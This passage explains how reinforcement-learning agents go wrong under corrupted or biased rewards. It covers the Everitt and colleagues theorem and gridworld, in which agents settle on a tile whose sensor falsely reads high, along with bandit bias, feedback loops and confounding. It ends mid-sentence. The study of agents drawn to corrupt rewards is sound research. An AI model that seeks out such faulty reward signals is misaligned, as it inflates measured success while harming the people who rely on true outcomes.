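An agent might do better if the faults were few and it took them into account. Everitt and colleagues examined this under assumptions that favor the agent. At most q states are corrupt, and the designers may have made some states safe. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state for as long as it likes. High true rewards are also common among the risky states. At most half of these states have a true reward below 0.5, at most a tenth have one below 0.1, and so on.

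They considered two idealised agents. Both start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every world in the class, and update it as they observe rewards. The first agent maximises the observed reward it expects to receive, as tabular Q-learning eventually does. The second accounts for the possibility that observed rewards are corrupt, so it treats them only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects.

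The theorem shows that for any q ≥ 2 and any number n ≥ q of risky states, there is a class of worlds that satisfies all the assumptions and in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step. The largest possible reward is 1, so both agents can fail almost completely when n is large.

Suppose there are ten risky states, at most two of which are corrupt, and the agent can move to any of them in one step. The observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After the agent has visited every state, further visits only repeat the same ten numbers, so it has nothing more to learn. It settles in the state with the highest expected true reward, which might be the one with an observed reward of 1.0.

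The same ten readings would also occur in a world where the state that reads 1.0 is truly worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1.0. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and it has as many high rewards as the assumptions require. The agent behaves the same way in every world with these readings, so in this one it earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0, a regret of 0.9, or 1 − 1/10.

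Distrusting the highest reading doesn't solve the problem. If the agent settled in the state that reads 0.8 instead, there would be another world in the class where that state is worth 0.1 and the lowest-reading state is worth 1.0. (For the second agent, the theorem requires that the prior makes one state look strictly best after the agent has seen everything. Only some very even priors fail to do this.)

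This is a worst-case result, and an agent might do much better on average. If faults are rare and fall on states at random, the state with the highest reading is usually a good one. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the agent prefers exactly the corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if the faults were unrelated to its choices. An agent looks for states with high readings, and a fault can give a state a high reading.

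Exploration can even make the bias worse, because it makes the agent more likely to find a state with a falsely high reward and learn to prefer it. Suppose one state in every thousand has a reward sensor stuck at the maximum. An agent that has visited 100 states at random has a 10% chance of having found a faulty one. The chance rises to 63% after 1,000 states and to over 99% after 5,000.

### Random actions can lead to the corrupt state

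An exploring agent's random actions do not always limit the time it spends in a corrupt state, as an example from Everitt and colleagues shows. The example has two states. The first has a true reward slightly below 1 and a working sensor. The second has a true reward of 0, but its sensor shows 1. From either state, one action leads to the first state and all the others lead to the second.

Suppose there are ten actions. One leads to the good state, which is worth 0.9, and the other nine lead to the corrupt state. An ε-greedy agent learns that those nine are the best. With ε = 0.1, it acts at random 10% of the time, and one random action in ten leads to the good state. It therefore spends 1% of its time there and earns 0.009 per step, when it could have earned 0.9. Even if it acted entirely at random, it would spend only 10% of its time in the good state.

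Softmax exploration does no better. The actions that lead to the corrupt state have Q-values 0.1 higher than the action that leads to the good state, because only the reward on arrival differs. At a temperature of 1, the agent spends 9.1% of its time in the good state. Lowering the temperature reduces this figure, and no temperature can raise it above 10%, a limit that would be 1% with a hundred actions.

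If nine actions led to the good state and only one led to the corrupt state, the same softmax agent would spend 89% of its time in the good state, even though it had learned the same wrong values. How well random actions protect the agent therefore depends on how many actions happen to lead to each state, which has nothing to do with the states' true rewards. (Choosing at random between the two states, instead of among the actions, would give the agent half its time in each.)

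### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues also tested these ideas in a simulation. At each step, an agent on a grid of 25 tiles can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There are one, two or four goal tiles, each with a reward of 0.9. Empty tiles give 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent isn't sent back to the start when it reaches a goal or the corrupt tile.

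Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The first used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration (ε = 0.1), and the second used Q-learning with softmax exploration (temperature 2). The others were quantilising agents, which walk at random until they have visited every tile, then pick a random tile with an observed reward of at least δ and stay there. The table gives the average rewards per step, with the standard deviation across runs.

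| Agent | Observed reward, 1 goal | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.923 ± 0.0003 | 0.0085 ± 0.00004 | 0.031 ± 0.005 | 0.0092 ± 0.0001 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.671 ± 0.0005 | 0.035 ± 0.00006 | 0.074 ± 0.0005 | 0.111 ± 0.0006 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 ± 0.15 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
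| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 ± 0.12 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 ± 0.076 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

The ε-greedy agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was about 0.92 regardless of the number of goal tiles, and its true reward did not steadily improve as goals were added. The tiny standard deviations show that it failed in nearly the same way in every run.

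The agent kept exploring. A tenth of its actions were random, and four out of five random actions would move it off the corrupt tile (if the tile isn't next to a wall), so it would have spent roughly 8% of its steps elsewhere, or some 80,000 steps in each run. If those steps were on empty tiles, they would have given it an average true reward of about 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 per step, which is close to what it got with one goal. The readings on those steps were all accurate, but none of them gave the agent a reason to stay away from the corrupt tile.

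The softmax agent also spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. It wandered more, so it earned a little more true reward and a lot less observed reward.

The quantilising agents usually earned far more true reward, but their results varied widely because a single random choice decides where the agent spends the rest of the run. No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so with all three values of δ the agent chooses from the same tiles, the goal tiles and the corrupt one. If it picks one at random, it should average about 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals roughly match these averages, but with one goal the agents with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 earned much less than 0.45, which Everitt and colleagues don't explain.

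Too little training can produce the same behavior as a badly chosen reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes an agent that heads for a pit after someone changes the reward for falling in. With a pit reward of 20, the pit is the best option under the rewards as written, and Q-learning learned to seek it in 10 out of 10 runs. With a pit reward of 5, the agent also went for the pit, but only because it hadn't yet learned the best policy, which avoids the pit unless the reward is above about 7.8. *Q-Learning Lab* reports that this second case was first mistaken for a reward problem. More exploration and training should correct the agent with the reward of 5, but would only reinforce the other agent's preference for the pit.

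### Biases that better sampling or estimation can reduce

Some biases arise from how an agent collects or processes its data, even if every reward is measured correctly. More exploration or a better estimator does help with these.

One such bias makes the average observed reward of an action too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this happens under many common rules for choosing actions. The agent tries an action more often after a lucky start, and the later results pull its average back down towards the truth, but it tries an action less often after an unlucky start, so that average stays too low.

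The simplest example has two actions that each either succeed (1) or fail (0). The agent tries each action once, then makes a third try with whichever did better, or the first action if they tie. Suppose both actions succeed half the time. The first action's average then works out as follows.

| First results | Probability | Third try | Expected average for the first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
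| First action succeeds | 0.5 | First action | 0.75 |
| Both fail | 0.25 | First action | 0.25 |
| Only the second succeeds | 0.25 | Second action | 0 |

The overall expected average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the true value. The shortfall comes from the last row, where the agent never goes back to correct a low first estimate.

A general formula for this bias appears in work by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*:

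bias = − Cov(average, number of tries) / E[number of tries]

If the agent tries an action more often when its average is high, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. ε-greedy, upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling rules all do this. The bias can be positive if the results determine when the experiment ends. Suppose an experimenter alternates between two actions and stops when the first one succeeds. If that action has a true success rate of 0.5, its expected average at the end is 0.69. Selecting the action with the best average also creates an upward bias, so the reported winner's average may be too high even though each action's average, considered separately, is too low.

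Exploration effectively reduces the downward bias. Nie and colleagues simulated two actions with true average rewards of 1.0 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After eight tries in total, the bias was −0.25 for an ε-greedy agent and −0.29 for a purely greedy one. With many more tries, the ε-greedy agent's bias essentially disappears, because it keeps returning to the actions it has neglected. The greedy agent's bias was still −0.2 after 1,000 tries.

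Another remedy, described by Nie and colleagues, is to take two independent samples at each step, using the first to decide what to try next and keeping the second for the estimate. The second samples don't influence the choices, so their average is unbiased, but the estimate uses only half the data. Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, limit the bias by using algorithms whose choices barely change if any single reward changes.

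Both remedies weaken the link between the rewards the agent has seen and the actions it tries next, but reward bias doesn't depend on that link. If measurements of B are 0.5 too high on average, new measurements will also be 0.5 too high on average, even if the agent chooses B at random.

Q-learning's maximisation bias is an estimation problem. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) showed how large it can be using simulated roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or leave for a reward of $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so its correct value is about −$0.05. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet to be between $22.63 and $22.67.

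Every round updated all of the actions, so too little exploration can't be the cause of the bias. After each bet the agent is back at the table, so the update for that bet includes the highest of all 171 estimates. This estimate usually belongs to a bet that has had a lucky run, and it raises the estimates of all the other bets. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, the estimated values were still between $9.58 and $9.64.

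Double Q-learning got close to the correct values much sooner. Its two tables learn from separate experiences, so a bet that was lucky in one table probably wasn't in the other. The estimates can be too low instead, but van Hasselt proved that both tables converge on the optimal Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

The remedy is less complete for agents that use neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors of any kind can raise the maximum, including those from a network's imperfect fit to the values. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the usual adaptation of the method to neural networks removes only part of the overestimation.

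Double Q-learning does not correct a biased reward, even in its tabular form. It works because the noise in the two tables is independent, but a faulty sensor adds the same average error to both. In the earlier example of two loops, both tables would converge on the same wrong value of 22 for loop B, and the agent would still choose loop B.

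## Can an agent that keeps updating its policy make the bias worse?

An agent that keeps updating its policy can make the bias worse if its estimates depend on which actions it has been taking. Updating the policy also changes the errors in the agent's next batch of data. If those errors push its estimates further from the truth, the agent acts on the worse estimates and collects worse data again. Li and colleagues call this extra error "reinforcement bias" and show that it worsens the endogeneity an analyst would face with a fixed dataset.

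Reinforcement bias requires an agent that fits one formula to many actions. An agent that keeps a table with a separate estimate for each action mostly avoids the bias, because its errors don't depend on how often it tries each action.

### The delivery platform, round by round

Return to the platform that decides how strongly to tie its riders' pay to performance. It observes the state of the market, S, and picks an incentive strength, A. In the model of Li and colleagues, the true reward is

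r(S,A) = θ\*SA − A²/2

The incentive earns θ\*SA, so it is worth more when S is high, and it costs A²/2, so the best choice is A = θ\*S. Riders press customers for good ratings, so the recorded reward is too high by βA² on average.

Suppose the platform knows the cost term and trusts its measurements, so it only has to learn θ\*. It adds A²/2 back to each recorded reward and fits a straight line to the result, with SA as the explanatory variable. The slope is its estimate of θ\*.

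Now let the data come from a policy A = θS, for some number θ. The average error is then

βA² = β · θS · A = βθ · SA

This is exactly proportional to SA, just like the real benefit of the incentive, so the regression adds the two together and returns θ\* + βθ. The platform adopts that number as its new θ, collects new data and fits the line again. With θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.3, a platform that starts with the best policy goes from 0.25 to 0.325, then to 0.348 and 0.354, and ends at 0.357. In general, if β is between −1 and 1, the rounds converge to

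θ = θ\* / (1 − β)

from any starting point. The table compares one round of analysis, on data from the best policy, with the end of the loop.

| β | Estimate after one round | Estimate after many rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0.175 | 0.192 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.278 |
| 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.450 | 1.250 |

When β is small, the loop adds little to the bias. At β = 0.8 it increases a bias of 0.2 to 1.0, and if β is 1 or more, the estimates grow without limit.

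The loop reduces the error slightly when β is negative, because the platform underestimates the benefit of incentives and weakens them, and weaker incentives come with smaller errors. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that feedback in automated decisions in general can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

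At the end of the loop, nothing in the platform's records looks wrong. With β = 0.3 again and S² averaging 1, the platform expects an average reward of 0.064 from its policy and records 0.064. But the true average reward is 0.026, and the best policy would have earned 0.031.

### When today's incentive changes tomorrow's market

The bias in the estimate is β times the slope of the policy (the incentive per unit of S). Stronger incentives therefore make the bias larger, and benefits that arrive later can lead the platform to use stronger incentives.

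For example, suppose strong incentives improve the service, which improves the market the next day. Tomorrow's S² averages 1 with no incentive and 1 + A² with an incentive of A. The platform knows this and has a discount factor of 0.9, but it still has to estimate θ\*.

The value of a state now has the form pS²/2 plus a constant, for some number p. A platform with the estimate θ picks A to maximise

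θSA − A²/2 + 0.9 · pA²/2

and the answer is A = kS with k = θ/(1 − 0.9p). Putting this back into the expression gives p = θk. If the platform knew that θ\* = 0.25, it would use a slope of k = 0.266, slightly above 0.25 because of the later benefit. But its regression returns 0.25 + 0.3k, and repeated rounds take it to a much higher slope.

| | Incentive has no effect on tomorrow | Incentive improves tomorrow's market |
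| --- | --- | --- |
| Best slope | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| Learned estimate of θ\* | 0.357 | 0.390 |
| Learned slope | 0.357 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best policy's true value that the platform earns | 82% | 30% |

The later benefit justifies a stronger incentive for any given estimate, and the stronger incentive inflates the estimate. The inflated estimate then makes a good market tomorrow look more valuable than it is, which seems to justify an even stronger incentive today.

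### What exploration does to the loop

One might hope that random variation in the incentive would break the loop. In this model it makes matters worse.

The calculation is short if today's incentive has no effect on tomorrow's market. Let the platform set A = θS + ν, where ν is a random amount, independent of S and of the rest of the measurement error, symmetric around zero, and with variance σ². It fits the same line as before, with an intercept. Write m for the average of S² and V for its variance. One round of regression then returns

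θ\* + βθ · (θ²V + 2mσ²) / (θ²V + mσ²)

With no exploration, the fraction is 1 and the bias is βθ, as before. As σ² grows, the fraction approaches 2, so the one-round bias rises towards 2βθ. (If the platform forced its line through the origin, the bias would rise towards 3βθ.)

This happens because, without exploration, the regression picks up the average error per unit of incentive, which is βA²/A = βA. With a lot of exploration, it picks up the marginal error from one more unit of incentive, which is the derivative of βA², or 2βA.

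If exploration continues while the platform repeats its rounds, the final slope rises too. The table uses θ\* = 0.25, β = 0.3, m = 1 and V = 2. The rewards are averages for the learned policy with its random part switched off, so they don't include the reward lost by exploring.

| Standard deviation of the random part | Final slope | Recorded reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.064 | 0.026 |
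| 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.078 | −0.034 |
| No limit | 0.625 | 0.078 | −0.039 |

The recorded reward improves on every row and the true reward gets worse.

The last row is also where an agent ends up if it learns the observed reward perfectly, by whatever method. The observed reward averages θ\*SA − (1/2 − β)A², so the best action for it is

A = θ\*S / (1 − 2β)

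which has a slope of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The platform would truly earn more with no incentive at all, which gives a reward of 0. The same holds for any β between 0.25 and 0.5. From 0.5 upwards the observed reward has no maximum, because a stronger incentive always records better.

So the platform that never explored did better than the one that learned everything it could from its records, partly by luck. Its formula was too rigid to capture the whole error, and the resulting misfit happened to improve its choices.

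Exploration could still be useful to a platform that is certain about the form of the true reward, including its coefficient of −0.5 on A². The platform could regress the recorded reward on SA and A², and with enough data the coefficients would be 0.25 and −0.2. It could then attribute the difference of 0.3 in the A² coefficient to bad measurement and take the coefficient on SA as θ\* = 0.25. This requires some variation in A beyond the policy itself, because SA and A² are proportional to each other when A = θS.

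The certainty is necessary because the same coefficients would otherwise also fit a world where incentives cost less than the platform thought and every measurement is right. The platform must also rule out errors proportional to SA, because it could not separate them from θ\* however much it explored.

### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

In the platform's case, the error grew with the action. *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, by Li, Luo and Zhang, describes a related loop in which the error depends only on the situation. The paper studies contextual bandits, where an agent sees some information about each visitor, picks one of several options and receives a reward. The agent's choices do not affect which visitors come next.

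One example is a website that chooses banners. When consumer sentiment is high, visitors click more, and the site also attracts more older visitors. Sentiment isn't in the data, so older visitors appear more likely to click than they are.

Their simplest model has a safe option, with a known average reward of c, and a risky option, with an average reward of αv, where v is a number that describes the visitor and α is unknown. Every reward also includes an error ε whose average depends on v. The agent estimates α by regression and takes the risky option when its estimate times v is larger than c. It learns about α only from visitors who get the risky option.

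If the estimate settles down at some value α̂, the agent takes the risky option when v > c/α̂. The estimate must then satisfy

α̂ = α + Cov(v, ε | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂)

The second term is the slope of the error among the visitors the agent selects. α̂ appears on both sides because the estimate determines which visitors the agent selects, and those visitors determine the estimate. An ordinary regression on all visitors would also be biased, but by a fixed amount. Li, Luo and Zhang call the difference between the two biases the self-fulfilling bias.

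The equation can have more than one solution. In the paper's numerical example, c = 1, the true α is 15, and v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A regression on all visitors would give 17. The equation has three solutions (2, 5 and 10), and most of the 500 simulated runs ended near 2 or 10.

The errors in this example follow a cubic curve in v. For that curve, the three solutions imply that a regression on visitors with v above a cutoff s gives 17 − 80s + 100s². We can use this formula to follow the agent's estimate.

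| Current estimate | Cutoff for the risky option | Slope among the selected visitors | Direction of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.250 | 3.3 | Down, towards 2 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 5.0 | Balanced |
| 8 | 0.125 | 8.6 | Up, towards 10 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 12.6 | Down, towards 10 |

The estimate moves gradually because each new visitor adds one data point to a growing record. The balance at 5 is unstable, so a little bad luck sends the agent to 2 and a little good luck sends it to 10.

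The two outcomes lead to very different losses. The risky option is truly better for every visitor with v above 0.067. An agent with an estimate of 10 uses a cutoff of 0.1 and loses less than 0.01 per visitor on average. An agent with an estimate of 2 gives the safe option to half of all visitors and loses an average of about 1.4 of a possible 7.5 per visitor. The loss never stops, so regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

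Two identical websites in the same environment can therefore settle permanently on different policies. Li, Luo and Zhang suggest this as one explanation for why seemingly similar firms continue to differ in their practices and performance.

Selection adds nothing to the ordinary bias if the average error is a linear function of v, because the error's slope is then the same above any cutoff.

### Where exploration helps, and where it does not

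Li and colleagues warn that the bias may also exist under policies that explore, and that random choices will not correct the estimate of α. They propose using an instrument, a variable that shifts v itself for reasons unrelated to the error.

They are right about the estimate, but exploration can greatly improve the decisions. Suppose the agent in the example decides by coin flip for a tenth of its visitors. The risky option then reaches some visitors with a low v even when the agent's estimate is 2, and a regression on all the risky-option data gives about 7.9, so the agent is no longer trapped at 2. The estimate instead settles at about 11, still well short of 15, but the resulting cutoff of 0.09 is close to the correct one.

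An agent that explored and compared the recorded rewards of both options at each v would learn the right cutoff. In this model the same error is added to both options, so for visitors with the same v, the recorded rewards average αv + E[ε | v] for the risky option and c + E[ε | v] for the safe one. The error cancels in the difference, leaving αv − c. The agent in the example goes wrong because it compares an inflated estimate with a value of c that it takes as known.

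The platform cannot remove its error by comparing incentive levels in the same market, because the error differs between levels and so does not cancel out.

### Equilibria of learners with a wrong model

The platform and the website both end at a fixed point: the estimate leads to a policy, and the policy generates data that lead back to the estimate. Economists have a general definition for this. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, consider agents who learn from data but whose set of possible explanations leaves out the true one. For a single agent, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a policy together with a belief that satisfies two conditions:

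- the policy is the best one if the belief is true
- the belief fits the data generated by that policy at least as well as any other explanation the agent considers.

"Fit" here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. This weighting lets the policy influence the belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

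One example is a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high one earns 20. The monopolist assumes sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The correct line has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the high price looks better. If the monopolist always charges 10, every line that fits the data makes the low price look better. The only equilibrium is to mix the two, charging the high price once in every 36 periods. The monopolist then believes that a is 40 and b is 3.33, so both prices seem to earn 66.7. More data doesn't correct this belief, so the monopolist keeps returning to the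 high price, which actually earns 48 less than the low one.

Economists had earlier studied agents who hold wrong beliefs because experiments are costly and they stop running them. Esponda and Pouzo point out that an agent with a wrong model can stay wrong "even if there is persistent experimentation". The platform illustrates both cases. Without exploration, its formula matches all of its data at a slope of 0.357, and only new actions could reveal a problem. With exploration, the formula no longer fits, but a platform that keeps using it picks the version that fits best, which has a higher slope.

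A wrong model doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In another of their examples, a worker chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax, without realising that the tax rate rises with income. The tax on an income of z is z²/4, and an effort of x brings an average income of x at a cost of x²/2. The best effort is 0.67. A worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on the next dollar chooses 0.8. But a worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to tax and income chooses the best effort. The line is the wrong shape for the tax, but its slope is right at the worker's own income, and the decision depends only on the slope.

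Exploration hurt the platform for the opposite reason. It improved the platform's estimate of the slope of the recorded reward, the part of that reward that the measurement error had distorted most.

Most of this literature takes the wrong model as given. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) instead studies when such a model would survive among interacting agents, with each model judged by its actual payoffs. Such competition could correct the platform, because a rival with better measurements would earn more, whatever the platform's own records showed.

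### A feedback loop in policing

A predictive policing system generates its own training data. It predicts where crime will occur, the police send patrols there, and the crimes those patrols discover go back into the system. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol, a popular predictive policing program, marked predominantly Black neighborhoods as crime hotspots, which reinforced existing inequities. New arrests in those neighborhoods then became further training data.

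*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove that predictive policing programs can keep sending police to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

A simple example has the same pattern. Two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second because the first used to have more patrols. The police now send every patrol to the district with more recorded arrests, where they make 10 arrests a month. After a year the totals are 180 and 40, so the first district's share of recorded arrests has risen from 60% to 82%.

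Ensign and Friedler found that reports from residents, which don't depend on patrols, weaken the loop but can't remove it on their own. In the example, 5 reports a month from each district would bring the totals after a year to 240 and 100. The first district's share would be 71% instead of 82%, but it would still get every patrol.

The error arises from counting discovered crimes, because a district without patrols records none. Ensign and Friedler show that changing the program's inputs, without changing the program itself, stops the feedback loop and lets the program learn the true crime rate. In the example, the police could count arrests per patrol and send a few patrols to the second district. The two rates would then be equal, provided that a patrol is as likely to discover a crime in one district as in the other. If officers recorded minor offences more readily in the first district,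 its rate per patrol would also be too high, and more patrols would not correct it.

Sometimes the people whose data would correct the error stop using the system. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition products that work worse for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so its new training data come increasingly from native speakers, and it can become even less accurate for non-native speakers. The developer can't fix this by varying how the product responds, because it gets no data from the speakers who have left.

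## What changes when the agent learns from records of other people's decisions?

When an agent learns from records of other people's decisions, its estimates can be biased even if every recorded reward is correct. The people may have acted on information that nobody wrote down. If that information also affects the reward, it is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the action and the reward.

A driver may brake because the road is icy, and ice also causes accidents. If the car's sensors don't detect ice, an agent can't tell from the log whether braking causes accidents. Wang, Yang and Wang (2020) use this example in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* to explain why driving logs can mislead an agent. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording every relevant factor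 can be expensive or even impossible. Unrecorded factors matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy from a fixed record and never tries an action itself.

### Seeing an action and choosing it

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors can see which is which, and they treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. The records contain the treatment and whether the patient survived, but not the severity.

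| | Survival if severe | Survival if mild | Average over all patients | Average in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Not treated | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Treatment raises the survival rate from 0.3 to 0.5 for severe patients and from 0.8 to 0.9 for mild ones, but it looks harmful in the records. Nine in ten treated patients were severe, so their average survival rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. Nine in ten untreated patients were mild, so their average is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75.

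The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the last two columns. E[R | s,a] is the average reward in cases where somebody took action a in state s. E[R | s, do(a)] is the average reward if someone imposes action a on every case in state s, whatever the decision-maker would have done. For treatment, the first is 0.54 and the second is 0.70. The agent needs the second because it will choose the action itself.

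To see where the gap comes from, write w for the hidden variable, p(w | s) for how common each value of w is, and ν(a | s,w) for the probability that the decision-maker takes a. Then

E[R | s,a] = Σ p(w | s) ν(a | s,w) r(s,a,w) / Σ p(w | s) ν(a | s,w)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ p(w | s) r(s,a,w)

where both sums run over w. The first average gives more weight to cases in which the decision-maker was likely to take a. Subtracting the second from the first gives the bias:

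b(s,a) = Cov( r(s,a,w), ν(a | s,w) ) / E[ ν(a | s,w) ]

In the hospital example, the reward bias is −0.16 for treatment and +0.20 for no treatment. It is zero if the decision-maker ignores w or if w does not affect the reward.

In another hospital, severity might be irrelevant, doctors might treat a random half of their patients, and treatment might really lower survival from 0.75 to 0.54. That hospital would produce the same records as the first, so the agent cannot determine the effect of treatment from records alone, however many it has.

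### What random assignment corrects

If a trial assigns treatment by coin flip, average survival is 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without, so the trial correctly shows that treatment improves survival. An agent that explores without seeing the severity also reaches this conclusion, even if the records initially led it to a wrong belief.

An exploring agent has another advantage: it chooses the actions itself, so it can work out how likely it was to take each one. *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses this advantage. Suppose the agent can see severity and copies the doctors' treatment rates of 90% and 10%. If it weights each treated patient by the inverse of that patient's chance of treatment, severe and mild patients count equally again and the average returns to 0.70. An analyst can't make this correction if the doctors' records leave out severity.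 Half of all patients were treated, so everyone's chance appears to be 50%, and the average stays at 0.54.

Now suppose the hospital follows up every treated patient but assumes untreated patients are alive unless it hears otherwise. As a result, the recorded survival rate for untreated patients is 0.2 too high in both severe and mild cases.

| Data | Treated | Not treated | Apparent effect of treatment |
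| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' decisions, accurate records | 0.54 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Coin flips, accurate records | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Doctors' decisions, missed deaths | 0.54 | 0.95 | −0.41 |
| Coin flips, missed deaths | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The last row is a perfectly randomised trial, and it still leads to the wrong choice. Randomising removes the 0.36 of bias from the doctors' choices, but not the 0.20 from the missed deaths. Even if severity were recorded, treatment would seem to make no difference to severe patients (0.5 against 0.5) and to harm mild ones (0.9 against 1.0).

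The way the doctors chose actions biases the records, and so does the failure to count some deaths. An agent that switches from these confounded records to its own experiments can remove the first bias but keep the second, and so still rank the options in the wrong order.

### When a correct experiment misses a better policy

Random assignment can also discard useful information. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with a casino that has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Players are drunk half the time, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Drunkenness and blinking together determine which machine a player is drawn to, though the players don't know it. The machines can detect whether a player is drunk, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly. An asterisk marks the machine the player would naturally choose.

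| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 0.10\* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20\* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10\* | 0.20\* | 0.40 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors test this by assigning players to machines at random, and find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time. These averages are correct, and they make the two machines look equally good.

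However, a player who always does the opposite of what he intended wins 45% of the time. When he is drawn to M1, either he is sober and the machines are not blinking, or he is drunk and they are. M2 then pays out with probability 0.50 or 0.40, respectively. When he is drawn to M2, M1 pays out with the same probabilities. No strategy can beat this, even one that uses the hidden variables directly, because the player always gets the better machine.

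Neither dataset reveals the 45% on its own, but the two together do. Half of the players sent to M1 at random would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. For the overall rate to be 30%, the other half must win at a rate x that satisfies

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x = 0.30

which gives x = 0.45. With more than two machines, this subtraction isn't generally enough. The experimenter can instead ask each player which machine he intends to play, and then randomise separately within each group.

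Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran simulations of 1,000 plays each and averaged the regret over 1,000 runs. They also tested a second set of payouts, in which M1 looks better under natural play (0.40 against 0.15 for M2) but M2 looks slightly better under random assignment (0.375 against 0.35 for M1).

| Agent | Regret, first casino | Regret, second casino |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
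| Thompson sampling that uses the intended choice | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| The same, with records of natural play and a further weighting rule | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The standard agent's regret in the first casino is what one would expect from earning 30% over 1,000 plays when a policy that earns 45% was available. Other common exploration rules also did no better than a coin flip. The records helped the last agent because they correctly show what happens to players who follow their intentions, so the agent only had to learn what happens to those who don't.

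Each machine does pay 30% to people who arrive at random, so this isn't reward bias. The standard agent does badly because its state leaves out the player's intention, which carries information about the hidden variables. A program that chooses only from recorded data has no such information of its own, but it can get some by asking a person who observes more than it does.

In the hospital example, suppose that treatment lowered mild patients' survival from 80% to 50%. In a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip, 50% of treated patients and 55% of untreated patients would survive. An agent that acted on this result would treat nobody, and 55% of patients would survive. The doctors, who can see severity, would save 62.5%. The agent could match them by asking for the doctor's recommendation first and learning to follow it. If it copied only the doctors' treatment rate, it would treat a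 random half of the patients and save 52.5%, fewer than if it treated nobody.

### Confounding over several steps

In a task with several steps, the hidden variable can affect the next state as well as the reward. Q-learning uses both in every update, so on confounded records it converges to the solution of

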